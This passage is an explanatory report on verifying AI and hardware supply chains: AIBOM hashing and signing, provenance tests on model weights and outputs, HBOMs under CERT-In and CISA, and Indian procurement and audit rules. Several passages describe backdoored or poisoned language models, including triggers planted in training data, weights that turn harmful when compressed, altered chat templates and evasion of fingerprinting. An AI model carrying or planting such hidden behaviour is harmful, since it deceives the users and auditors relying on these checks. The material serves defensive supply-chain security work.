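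A developer could reveal even less by keeping the list to itself and answering questions about it. When researchers found a bad dataset, they would publish its name and hashes, and each developer would tell its customers whether it had trained a model on those files. This would work much like a VEX statement for data and protect most trade secrets. It is probably the best compromise for a security team, if developers keep good records and answer within hours. But customers would have to trust the answer, and a developer that had used the data without permission would have a strong reason to deny using it.

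## How to check that a list is true

Anyone can type a false entry into a bill of materials, but the bank can check parts of its AIBOM with hashes, digital signatures and statistical tests of the model. A signature can prove which publisher released a model, but complete models are still rarely signed on the sites where most people download them. Tests of a model's weights can reveal an undisclosed base model. In a 2025 experiment, one such test detected all 69 related pairs among 21 models. None of these checks can show that a model is free of hidden behaviour.

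### Four questions about a model

| Question | How the bank can check | Whom it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Has the file changed? | Compare hashes | Whoever supplied the expected hash |
| Who vouches for it? | Check the signature | The signer, and whoever confirmed the signer's identity |
| Was it made as described? | Read a signed attestation, or repeat the process | The people and machines that recorded the process |
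| Is it safe? | Test its behaviour | The testers, who can try only some of the possible inputs |

A good answer to one question does not imply a good answer to the next. For example, a file may be exactly as its author uploaded it and still contain malware.

### Hashing the files

To check whether a model has changed, the bank's engineers compute a hash of each file and compare it with the one in the AIBOM. They need to get the expected hash from a source an attacker doesn't control. If it appears only on the download page, someone who broke into the publisher's account could replace both the model and the hash.

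Hashing a large model doesn't have to be slow. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) timed hashing on 140 GB of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. Hashing the data during the download added less than 0.1% to the time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read everything from the disk again.

A file can also change after the check. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking a model when it arrives and again just before loading it into memory.

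### Signing the hashes

A signature ties the hashes to a person or organisation. The publisher signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) formalised a signature format for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the publisher's software hashes every file in the model, puts the hashes in one list and signs the list.

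To check a signed model, the bank's software would:

1. confirm that the signer is a publisher the bank trusts
2. use the public key to check that nobody has altered the signed list
3. hash the downloaded files
4. compare the hashes with the list and reject the model if any of them differ.

The bank has to trust that the public key belongs to the publisher and that nobody has stolen the matching private key. Publishers can avoid keeping a long-term private key by using Sigstore, a signing service. They log in with an existing account and receive a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the signature. The bank then has to trust the login provider and the service that issues the certificates.

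The bank also has to decide in advance whose signature it expects. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to enter the signer's identity and login provider. The owner of the fake OpenAI repository discovered in May 2026 could have signed it with their own key, and software that accepted any valid signature would have let the model through. Requiring OpenAI's signature would have blocked it, but that rule is practical only if OpenAI signs its genuine releases.

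A signature protects only the files on the list. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and settings, which an attacker can then change without invalidating the signature. The attacker behind the malicious Hugging Face models changed the chat template in their own models. If someone did the same to an honest publisher's model, a signature covering every file would expose the change. It would not stop attackers who publish under their own names, because they can sign their own malware.

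An attacker who controls the storage could also substitute an older model with a known flaw, and the publisher's signature on it would still be valid, so Kliukovkin wants software to check the model's name and version as well as the signer. If the publisher signs the model only when uploading it, an insider could alter the weights between training and release. CoSAI therefore recommends signing after training and again at release.

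### How widely developers sign models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks them with a "Signed" badge, which shows that a signature exists, but the bank would still have to check its own copy.

Google has experimented with automatic signing on Kaggle, a website for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signed each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers did not have to learn a new tool, which probably matters more for adoption than the details of the format.

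Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models. Signing tools for ordinary code are older, but *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on only 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded code changes.

Checking lags behind signing, and according to Kliukovkin, organisations that download a model to run it still have to arrange the check themselves. He has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used program for running models, but its developers were still reviewing the idea in July 2026.

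### Attestations and repeated builds

A signed list of hashes does not show how the publisher made the files, but the publisher can also sign an attestation that names the process and its inputs. The bank's attestation might state that a certain training program produced version 2.1 of the loan-enquiry assistant from a base model and a set of customer messages, each identified by its hash. An outsider could confirm that the signature was valid and that the hashes matched the stored files, but would have to rely on the bank's claim that those files were used in the training.

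A record that the training system writes automatically is better evidence than one an engineer types in later, although whoever controls the system can still falsify the record. In 2025 OpenSSF's format covered only the hashes and the signature, and its developers planned to add details such as training data and hardware.

Repeating the process is a stronger check, because anyone can see whether it produces the same file. Retraining a large model could cost millions of dollars, but compressing one is cheap. The original developer's signature does not cover compressed copies that other people make.

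Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a common format for compressed models, in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). Two had no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything their method needed to rebuild the file exactly. GGUF has no field for the software settings and type of computer used, so publishers could record these only on the model card, and none did so fully. By comparison, automated tests can rebuild over 96% of the packages in a recent version of Debian, a free operating system.

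The researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories, but the model cards gave enough information for only one. When they added two more details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and a list of how precisely to store each part of the model, the weights in seven of the eight files matched the originals exactly on a standard type of processor.

All four repositories came from one unusually open publisher, so the success rate elsewhere may be lower. The publisher also supplied the calibration file that guided the compression. When the researchers recomputed one of these files from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly, and the new version produced a different compressed model. An exact rebuild is therefore very difficult without the original calibration file.

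### The design of TAIBOM

Safronov and colleagues designed TAIBOM, short for Trusted AI Bill of Materials, to connect signed records across a whole AI system. Each dataset, program, configuration and set of weights has its own record with a version and a hash. For the bank's assistant, one record would describe the customer messages and another the training program, including its SBOM. A third would link both to the resulting weights, and a fourth would link those weights to the assistant that customers use.

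If researchers found a flaw in the training program, the bank could follow the links to every assistant it had made with that program. If someone replaced the weights on the bank's server, the new weights' hash would not match the one on record.

There is little evidence that TAIBOM works. Safronov and colleagues compared it with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering and tracing known flaws. Their comparison is a table of features, with no measurements of accuracy, speed or cost. They also overstate TAIBOM's ability to detect poisoned data, because hashes do not reveal examples planted before the data was signed.

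The TAIBOM paper acknowledges that "trusted" does not mean "secure", since the system relies on honest data providers and signers. TAIBOM also has no procedure yet for withdrawing an attestation when a component is found to be compromised. This is a serious gap, because the bank would need to know quickly which of its signed records were no longer reliable.

Very large datasets are another problem. Safronov and colleagues suggest signing samples of the data instead of all of it, but sampling can miss small changes. Suppose an attacker altered *m* of the *N* blocks in a dataset, and the bank checked *n* at random. Its chance of finding at least one altered block would be about 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the attacker had altered 250 of a million blocks, the bank would have a 22% chance of noticing if it checked 1,000, and would have to check about 12,000 to reach 95%.

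### AIBOMs in secure research environments

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) took measurements in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*. They extended CycloneDX for trusted research environments, which are secure systems for analysing sensitive data such as health records. Their software records the libraries and settings before, during and after each analysis, hashes the model and the results, looks up known flaws, and then signs the AIBOM.

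| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding errors in 25 AIBOM files | Found all the format errors |
| Rebuilding the software environment at four sites | 98.7% match overall; identical containers at three sites |
| Matching components with known flaws in 17 workflows | Precision 96.2%, recall 91.4% |
| Analyst's time for each check | 41 minutes, down from 110 |

The 98.7% figure refers to the software around the model. Reinstalling the same libraries is much easier than retraining a model and getting the same weights. The main example was also a fairly simple program for predicting cancer outcomes, so the result may not apply to a large language model.

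The precision figure needs similar care. Radanliev and colleagues benchmarked their tool against two other scanners, which doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit each flaw. Many of the matches could be false alarms, as Zhou and colleagues found with other scanners. The tool also missed nearly 9% of the known flaws, mainly because of undocumented libraries and unclear version numbers.

The saving of 69 minutes per check is promising, but it comes from a controlled trial, and the researchers have yet to study independent organisations. The design also has a weakness, because the recording programs run in the same container as the analysis. Malicious code that took over the container might be able to falsify the record before the software signed it.

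### Comparing the weights of two models

All these records exist only if someone is willing to make them. A publisher who wants to hide a base model can leave it out of the records, but the weights may still show where the model came from.

A new model's weights start as random numbers. Two models trained separately start from different numbers, so their weights should match position by position no more often than by chance. A model made by further training a base model starts from that model's weights and usually stays close to them.

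*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test based on this difference. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary. If two models are unrelated, there is no particular reason for the fifth unit of one to resemble the fifth unit of the other. The test pairs the units of the two models by similarity and checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement if the models were unrelated.

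The researchers tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens (short pieces of text), more than a third as many as in its original training. Ordinary further training, such as on the bank's 40,000 exchanges, would therefore be very unlikely to prevent this test from detecting a base model.

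Someone can disguise a model more effectively by deliberately shuffling its units after training, which leaves its answers unchanged but ruins the match between positions. Zhu and colleagues made a second test that lines up the units by how they respond to inputs before comparing them. It identified every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained entire layers from scratch, and gave the expected results for 141 unrelated pairs. However, it does not produce an exact p-value.

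The second test can also compare models with different structures. This is useful because, as *FNF* (2026) points out, most methods assume that both models have the same structure. The makers of SOLAR 10.7B, for example, built it by expanding Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48. Neither of Zhu and colleagues' tests is meant to detect a model that learned by imitating another model's answers, because such a model would have started from its own random weights.

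A match between two models does not show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng et al., 2026) works this out by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose two developers train the same base model for different tasks. Their changes to the weights usually have little in common, so the lines from the base model to the two new models form roughly a right angle. The angle at each new model is narrower, about 45 degrees if the changes are equally large. The model at the widest angle is therefore probably the parent.

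This method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions on a set of 176 language models. The test treated publishers' declarations on Hugging Face as the correct answers, so a few of those answers may be wrong.

### Comparing the answers of two models

For a model it rents over the internet, the bank can compare the model's answers with those of a suspected base. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same random prompts, along with several unrelated "control" models. They avoid prompts with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". For each model, they calculate how often its next token is the same as that of the model under test:

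similarity = prompts with the same next token ÷ all prompts

Suppose the suspected base agrees with the rented model on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts, or 40%, and the closest control agrees on 750, or 25%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. The test reports a match only if the suspected base agrees with the rented model statistically significantly more often than every control does. The researchers correct for the number of comparisons, so the overall risk of a false result from chance stays at 5%.

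On more than 600 models, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90%. Li and colleagues later ran it on their own models and measured a precision of 99.32% and a recall of 91.25%. It found 146 of 160 true descendants and raised one false alarm in 2,400 unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing a single base model with all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face would produce over 1,300 false alarms. This is a rough estimate based on one error, but it is a good reason to treat a match as grounds for investigation rather than proof.

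The 5% limit covers only errors due to chance. Two unrelated models may also give similar answers because they learned from similar data. In the tests by Nikolić and colleagues, using more prompts identified more true descendants but lowered precision, because it also picked up these weaker resemblances. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, precision fell below 10% on the more varied of the two sets of models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for lacking proven limits on such errors and proposes a method that also allows for several ancestors.

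Heavy retraining can make a model's answers drift away from those of its base model. Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with, and Nikolić and colleagues did not try to address it. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test, also assumes that the provider has not adapted the model to avoid detection, which may well not hold if the provider is hiding something. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found ways around most existing fingerprinting schemes, which identify a model by its responses to chosen prompts. The bank should therefore give little weight to a negative result if it has other reasons for suspicion.

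### The leaked model Miqu-70B

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a language model called Miqu-70B on Hugging Face with almost no information about its origin. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, then said that a customer's employee had leaked the model and that Mistral had made it by retraining Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights that it descended from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

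If the bank had downloaded Miqu before Mensch's explanation, a matching hash would have shown only that it had the file the anonymous user posted. The user could also have signed the file, and the signature would have been valid. A signed attestation from Mistral's training system could have named Llama 2, but someone leaking a model has no reason to include one.

Comparing the weights could have revealed the base model without anyone's cooperation. The bank would first have had to suspect Llama 2, which would not have been difficult because Miqu had the same architecture. The bank would then have known that Llama 2's licence and weaknesses might also apply to Miqu, but not that Mistral had made the model or that the copy was leaked.

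### Hidden behaviour in a correctly signed model

A model can pass all these checks and still be dangerous. If an attacker planted a trigger in the training data before anyone computed a hash, the hashes would match, the signature would be valid and the attestation would be true.

An exact rebuild can reproduce an attack. Liu and Tsai say their method does not detect one such case, in which an attacker designs full-size weights that behave normally but become harmful when someone compresses them. An honest volunteer could compress the model, record every setting and sign the result, and anyone who repeated the work would get the same harmful file.

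The bank therefore has to test how its model behaves, and it should test the compressed copy that customers will use. Even then, tests that use only ordinary questions are likely to miss a hidden trigger.

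## What a hardware bill of materials can show

An organisation can use a hardware bill of materials (HBOM) to find recalled parts, banned suppliers and outdated firmware in its equipment. An HBOM is much less useful for finding counterfeit chips and hidden circuits, because detecting those takes X-rays and other tests. India already makes manufacturers of internet-connected cameras document where their main chips come from. By March 2026 it had certified 507 camera models, none from a Chinese company, according to traders.

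### CERT-In's 20 elements

CERT-In lists 20 minimum elements for an HBOM. The table below groups them and fills them in for one of the rented GPU servers that run the bank's loan-enquiry assistant. The groups and entries are illustrative.

| Group | Elements | Entry | Who has the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Name, version, details, model number | Server with eight GPUs, revision 2 | Cloud company |
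| Individual unit | Serial number, manufacturing date | Number on the label; March 2026 | Cloud company |
| Maker and seller | Manufacturer name and location, supplier information and location | Server company in Taiwan; distributor in Singapore | Cloud company |
| Support | Warranty or maintenance contract | Three years | Cloud company |
| Component | Technical specification, technology node (the generation of chip-making process), power supply | GPU; 4 nanometres; 700 watts | GPU company |
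| Component's seller | Supplier information, supplier location | GPU company in the US | Server company |
| Legal terms and quality | Compliance, licence information, test result | Safety certificate; firmware licence; passed factory test | Server and GPU companies |
| Parts of parts | Sub-component | Memory, circuit board and other parts, each with its own entry | GPU company and its suppliers |

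CERT-In's table lists "supplier information" and "supplier location" twice, first for whoever sold the server and then for whoever sold the component to the server company. A program that reads the list by label could easily confuse the two suppliers.

The table also mixes facts about a hardware model with facts about a single machine. CERT-In wants a separate HBOM for each model or version, but every server has its own serial number. Customers can resolve this in their internal HBOM, which CERT-In tells them to build from the supplier's by adding details of their own equipment.

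The most serious omission from the 20 elements is the firmware version. CERT-In mentions it only in its recommendations, which require HBOMs for government and public sector bodies to include it, along with origin, criticality and known vulnerabilities. A supplier to a private bank could complete all 20 elements without giving the firmware version, which the bank would probably check most often.

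### CISA's framework

CISA published its voluntary guidance, *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023), two years earlier. A group of government agencies and technology companies wrote the framework, which has 47 fields. Buyers choose the fields they need for one of three purposes: obeying the law, assessing security or making sure they can still get parts.

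| Subject | CERT-In, 2025 | CISA, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Manufacturer's and supplier's addresses | Separate fields for headquarters, factories, and the site that assembles and tests a chip |
| Batch of a component | No field, only a manufacturing date | Date or lot code |
| Firmware version | In the recommendations | Part of the version field, "as shipped" |
| Known vulnerabilities | In the recommendations | None |
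| Supply problems | None | Alternative manufacturer, delivery time, share bought from each supplier |
| Warranty and test results | Yes | None |

Fifteen of CISA's fields record locations. One reason is a US law that presumptively bans imports of goods made even partly in China's Xinjiang region, so an importer may need to know where each part came from. CERT-In's table has a single address for the manufacturer, which could be a head office far from the factory.

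CISA's framework is better for tracing a part, while CERT-In's is better for maintaining installed equipment. CERT-In recommends the CycloneDX format but also accepts an organisation's own XML or JSON format, so two of a bank's suppliers could send it lists that no single program can read.

### What a cloud customer can see

The bank could fill in very little of the table by itself. Its engineers can usually run a command that shows the GPU's model and firmware version. Some GPUs can also produce a digitally signed report stating that they are genuine and listing the firmware they are running. But the engineers normally can't inspect the server's power supplies, its network card or its management controller, a small separate computer through which the cloud company restarts and updates the machine.

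The cloud company may also move the assistant to a different server overnight, and a list of the first server's parts would no longer describe what the bank is using. It makes more sense for the cloud company to keep the HBOMs. The bank's contract could require the company to answer within a day whether any server the bank uses contains a particular part.

The cloud company's knowledge is limited too. It can read the label on the server but has to ask the server company who made the circuit board.

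### Lists within lists

CERT-In's "sub-component" element makes an HBOM recursive, meaning any part with parts of its own gets the same kind of entry. CISA suggests a separate sheet for each assembly. The server's sheet would list the GPU board, whose own sheet would list the GPU and its memory, and so on. If the server had 20 parts and every part at each level had 20 of its own, the third level would have 8,000 entries.

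Suppliers several steps back are hard to identify because each company usually has contracts only with its direct suppliers. The server company can demand a list from the maker of its circuit boards, but it has no agreement with the firm that supplied the board maker's capacitors. The board maker may also refuse to name that firm, because a competitor could use the information or the server company could buy from the firm directly.

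Even one chip can involve several companies. In CISA's example, one company sells the chip, a second manufactures it and a third assembles and tests it. A manufacturer may also buy the same component from two suppliers, half from each. An HBOM for the server model would then show that split, but not which supplier's components are in the bank's server.

Inconsistent naming is as much a problem in hardware lists as in software lists. CISA points out that Samsung's 64 GB DDR4 memory has 21 part numbers, and that the chip company ASE also appears as "Advanced Semiconductor Engineering". A search for one name could miss the others. CISA's framework leaves open how buyers should verify an HBOM.

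### What the list can catch

Suppose a manufacturer recalls one batch of power regulators because they overheat. If the cloud company had recorded only CERT-In's elements, it would have to use manufacturing dates to estimate which servers were affected, and might open many that had no faulty part. Lot codes would let it find the affected servers in minutes.

An HBOM is also useful for finding banned suppliers. CISA notes that a supplier's statement that its product complies with the law is reliable only for the day it was written, but a buyer can check an HBOM again whenever a government bans another company. The buyer still has to research who owns each supplier. For example, American restrictions on the Chinese radio maker Hytera also cover its subsidiaries and affiliates, and some of its equipment carries the brand name PowerTrunk.

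Outdated firmware is easier to find with an HBOM on the day of delivery than later. CISA's version field describes the product as the supplier shipped it, so the entry is wrong after the first firmware update. CERT-In tells customers to correct their internal HBOMs whenever they update firmware or replace a component. Reading the version from the device, where possible, is safer than relying on the HBOM.

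### Counterfeits and added circuits

A counterfeit chip carries the name and model number of the genuine one, so an HBOM entry for it looks normal. The server company may not know that its distributor sold it a fake. Laboratories look for counterfeits by examining a chip's markings under a microscope, measuring its electrical behavior and X-raying it to compare the inside with a genuine sample. The most thorough test is to open the chip, but this destroys it, so a buyer can test only a few chips this way.

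CERT-In overstates what an HBOM does when it says that an HBOM lets security teams detect malicious implants. Someone who secretly adds a circuit will leave it off the list. CERT-In's advice on audits is more accurate, because an inspector with a complete list can compare it with the actual board and investigate anything extra.

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had examined Chinese solar power inverters and found unexplained communications equipment in some of them. An accurate HBOM would have helped the inspectors notice the extra parts sooner, but they would still have had to open the inverters.

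Tampering inside a listed part is even harder to find. The pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024 had explosives hidden in their battery packs, which an HBOM would have listed only as batteries.

### Trusted sources for telecom equipment

In 2021 India's National Security Council Secretariat ordered telecom operators to install new equipment only from "trusted sources". Operators apply through an online portal, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator assesses the vendor and the sources of its components, according to Capacity's *Indian government security portal ‘holds up operators’ 5G plans’*.

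The system started slowly. Capacity reported that the head of the operators' association had received some clarifications but no approvals. Later, Voice&Data's *NCSC Gives "Trusted Source" Status to Tejas, Cisco, Nokia and Ericsson* reported four approvals and said that three operators had used a one-time exception to install critical equipment. Huawei had not completed its documents, and ZTE was still waiting. Neither Chinese company had received certification by the time of RCR Wireless' *India’s DoT scrutinizes Chinese gear in national 5G networks*. The government does not appear to have published how many products it approved or refused.

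Equipment is approved only once. According to Mint, Indian manufacturers told officials at a meeting that the government sampled little of the equipment and could not check it after installation. A vendor could therefore change a component supplier after approval without anyone noticing.

The order also applied only to new equipment. According to Inc42's *Centre Asks Jio, Airtel, Vi For Chinese Equipment Details*, the telecom department had to ask the operators what Chinese equipment remained in their older networks. Free Press Journal's *India Mulls Replacing Legacy Chinese Telecom Equipment, Seeks Cost Estimates From Telcos* reports that the Home Ministry also wanted to know what it would cost to replace. A simple register would have listed the remaining equipment, but officials would have needed HBOMs to find Chinese chips inside other companies' products.

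Since 2023 India has also required laboratory tests for some telecom equipment. The US Trade Representative complained in 2025 that the standard was outdated, that India had approved too few laboratories and that manufacturers had to disclose source code or internal test results, according to Rediff (2025). India had already relaxed the rules for routers and Wi-Fi equipment in October 2024. Manufacturers can get a provisional certificate by declaring that a product meets most of the requirements and submitting it for testing. The Department of Telecommunications (2025) extended this arrangement for two years from January 2026.

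Bhushan, in *How DoT's Streamlining of Rules could Spur Local Telecom Growth*, counts 107 provisional certificates and nine laboratories. He also reports that variants of one home internet device had different hashes despite having the same software version, because of the way chip suppliers' tools build the software. Each variant needed its own certificate, but the department has since agreed to test such variants as a group. A buyer who finds an unexpected hash in an HBOM should therefore ask the supplier about it before assuming someone tampered with the device.

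### Testing rules for cameras

India's camera rules go further because laboratories examine the product as well as the paperwork. The rules first applied to cameras bought by the government. The deadline for all other internet-connected cameras moved from October 2024 to 9 April 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *CCTV firms brace for disruption as India tightens regulations*. Shops could sell old imported stock until 31 March 2026.

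The rules come with detailed instructions to laboratories, STQC's *Guidance on supply chain security aspects covered in the Essential Requirements* (2024). STQC is the IT ministry's testing and certification directorate. A manufacturer has to submit:

- a bill of materials for critical hardware, such as the system-on-chip (SoC), which combines the camera's processor and other main functions
- invoices for the SoC and firmware, unless it developed them itself
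- design documents, the circuit board layout and X-ray images of the board
- source code for any proprietary network protocol.

The laboratory traces the SoC and firmware from purchase to the finished camera, and tests the camera's physical ports for unauthorised access. This is much stronger evidence than a list alone, but it still has gaps, because the manufacturer supplies the X-rays and an invoice shows who sold a chip but not necessarily who made it.

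STQC also tells laboratories to verify that the SoC and firmware do not come from a country that shares a land border with India, such as China. The published requirements contain no such clause. The Chinese company Xiaomi learned of a similar restriction when officials cited "internal guidelines" and asked for more details about two of its contract manufacturers, according to Firstpost's *India makes software, hardware testing mandatory for CCTVs amid Chinese spying concerns* (2025), a Reuters report.

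At a meeting on 3 April 2025, manufacturers had asked for more time, but the government refused. By 28 May, 342 applications were pending, and laboratories had finished testing for 35 of them, only one from a foreign company. The 15 laboratories could handle 28 applications at once, so the rest would have taken more than ten rounds. South Korea's Hanwha warned that the industry would lose millions of dollars. Infinova, a Chinese manufacturer, objected to repeated factory audits, sharing source code and retesting after firmware upgrades. Having to retest every upgrade may lead manufacturers to delay fixing security flaws.

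Approvals sped up. Free Press Journal's *India's New CCTV Component Norms May End Chinese Presence From Market* (2026) reports a total of 507 certified models, compared with about 6,000 on the market a year earlier. It also cites industry executives who said the government was refusing to certify Hikvision, Dahua, TP-Link and any camera with a Chinese chipset. There is no official count of refusals. China's foreign ministry had accused India of using national security to suppress Chinese companies.

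The change raised prices for buyers. A Delhi traders' association put the increase at 15–20%, according to The Week's *CCTV companies to sell only made-in-India products from Apr 1* (2026). Business Standard's *Homegrown firms rush to fill network camera gap as Chinese players blocked* (2026) reports that manufacturers moved their purchases of SoCs from China to Taiwan, South Korea, the US and Singapore. Disclosure backed by a ban on sales can therefore change where parts come from, but the certification figures do not show whether the new cameras are harder to hack.

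In November 2026, Indian intelligence agencies warned about Chinese processors and firmware in cameras sold as "Made in India". Singh's *Intelligence Agencies Flag Security Risks In ‘Made In India’ CCTV Cameras* quotes an official who wanted "hardware-level verification" because a label may not reveal such risks. Some of these cameras may be older than the certification rules, so the warning does not prove that certification failed.

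### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

India has no similar tests for the GPUs that run AI systems, and a dispute in 2025 showed how hard it would be to settle suspicions about them. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the American chip company Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator published no technical evidence. It noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to include location tracking, and said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

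Nvidia denied the accusation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on 5 August that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and that building them in would be a gift to hackers. Both sides had other interests, since Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China and the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

An HBOM could have settled only a small part of this. If inspectors had confirmed that a complete list matched the board, they could have ruled out a separate satellite receiver or radio. But an HBOM lists a modern GPU, with its billions of transistors, as one entry. A shutdown function could be in the chip's circuits or firmware without adding a part. Nvidia would also have written the list, so a regulator that distrusted the company would have had little reason to believe it.

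Location tracking doesn't need an extra part either. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that lets customers check where their GPUs are. The software can estimate a GPU's location from how long messages take to travel between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. A GPU's HBOM would be the same with or without this software.

Independent experts could learn more by reviewing the chip's design and firmware and by watching its network traffic, although they could still miss a function that stays inactive during testing. A cheaper precaution is for the bank to ask the cloud company to block and record unexpected outside connections from its GPU servers, which would make it harder for anyone to send a hidden shutdown command or collect data.

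## How buyers, regulators and auditors use the lists

CERT-In's guidelines on bills of materials carry no penalty, but a contract, a regulator or an auditor can still require an organisation to follow them. Indian financial regulators already expect firms to obtain SBOMs. The pressure to produce AIBOMs has come mainly from audits, because CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines of 4 November 2026 include them among the items for auditors to check. Under those guidelines, outside auditors should examine every AI system except those with the lowest risk. But organisations rate the risk themselves, and India had only 237 approved auditing firms in March 2026.

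### Government contracts

A government buyer can turn a recommendation into a condition of sale, as India has done with CCTV cameras. According to PIB's *Government has strengthened the legal framework pertaining to network security* (2026), departments may not buy CCTV equipment that fails the national rules on documents and testing. For AI systems, CERT-In only recommends that public buyers demand an AIBOM.

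The government also buys audits, and those contracts can make CERT-In's guidelines compulsory for the auditor. In April 2026 NICSI, a government-owned company that buys IT services for public bodies, approved the Mumbai firm AAA Technologies to audit critical government applications. NICSI (2026) planned to divide audits of about 80 applications among several firms. AAA has to comply with CERT-In's audit policy of July 2025, so ignoring it would breach AAA's contract, whatever the policy's legal status.

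The contract was not designed for AI. AAA's task list includes software composition analysis, which identifies a program's components, but doesn't mention SBOMs or AIBOMs. The fixed prices run from 1.08 million rupees for a small application to 1.78 million for a large one that uses Aadhaar, the national identity system. Size is a points score based on the number of user interfaces, login systems, servers, other connections and types of sensitive data. A department with an assistant like the bank's might have one interface (3 points), one login system (4), four servers (1) and two types of sensitive data (2). Its total of ten points would make it small, since medium starts at 25. The auditor would be paid the lowest price even if tracing the base model and its training data took weeks.

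NICSI's payment terms are a bigger problem. In its July 2025 policy, CERT-In says an auditor's fee should not depend on the result or on a report that all the problems are closed. But AAA can send its invoice only after it has rechecked the application and submitted a certificate of "Safe and secure environment compliance", so an auditor that keeps finding problems waits longer to be paid.

The Quint calls procurement "the cheapest lever" and says government buyers should demand an audit certificate for any AI system that poses at least a moderate risk. This would be simple to enforce, since the buyer could refuse to sign the contract without one. But a department would also need the AIBOM to check whether its new system contains a compromised component.

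### Financial and power regulators

India leaves most AI rules to the regulators of each sector, according to Chambers' *MeitY unveils India's approach towards regulating artificial intelligence*. Some of these regulators have required SBOMs since 2024.

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates stock exchanges, brokers and mutual funds, included SBOMs in its Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework, as the security company CyberNX notes. Regulated firms must obtain SBOMs for their critical software, including indirect dependencies and hashes. If a firm cannot get one for an old or proprietary product, its board must approve the exception and the plan for managing the risk.

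Auditors check compliance with the framework. The National Stock Exchange requires a broker's auditor to mark each item "Compliant", "Non-Compliant" or "Not Applicable", and to justify each "Not Applicable". The exchange doesn't treat the report as complete until the broker's managers have commented on it. These requirements make it harder for the auditor or the broker to overlook a missing document.

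The Reserve Bank of India told the banks and other firms it regulates to follow CERT-In's SBOM guidelines and obtain SBOMs from their own developers and suppliers. CyberNX cites the Reserve Bank's Advisory 11 of 2024 as the source. The bank in the running example would therefore need an SBOM for its loan-enquiry assistant.

Under the Central Electricity Authority's 2021 guidelines, power companies should buy computing and communications equipment from trusted sources, or test it for malware and hidden malicious circuits before using it. They can do either without keeping a list of the equipment's parts.

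All these rules date from before July 2025, when CERT-In introduced the AIBOM, and none of them names it. The Reserve Bank's advisory comes closest to covering it, because CERT-In's current SBOM guidelines also cover AIBOMs. But a bank could argue that it has to follow only the software guidelines that existed in 2024. The Reserve Bank could settle this with one sentence in a new advisory.

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) may go further. Its *FREE-AI Committee Report* (August 2025) recommends that financial firms keep an inventory of their AI models, with each model's uses, dependencies and risks, and update it at least every six months. The report is advice to RBI from a committee it appointed, so it doesn't yet bind firms. Such an inventory would contain some of the same information as a set of AIBOMs, without the hashes or the machine-readable format.

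### The July 2025 audit policy

Firms regulated by the Reserve Bank and SEBI must have their cybersecurity audited by CERT-In's empanelled auditors, according to Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence*. Those auditors work under CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), which include all of its guidelines in an audit's scope by default. An auditor could therefore compare a bank's records with the guidelines on bills of materials.

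The policy also covers dedicated audits of bills of materials for software, AI and quantum products, but not hardware. The auditor looks for known flaws, licensing problems and risks from outside suppliers.

If the auditor found that the bank had no AIBOM, the bank would have to fix the problem or its head would have to formally accept the risk. Many managers would probably rather produce the list than accept the risk of not having one. The auditor would also have to send CERT-In information about the audit within five days of finishing it.

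CERT-In gives auditors a reason to be thorough. It can put a firm on a watch list after a first report that missed one or two vulnerabilities, suspend it for repeated failures, and remove it from its list of approved auditors if it fails to cover the agreed scope.

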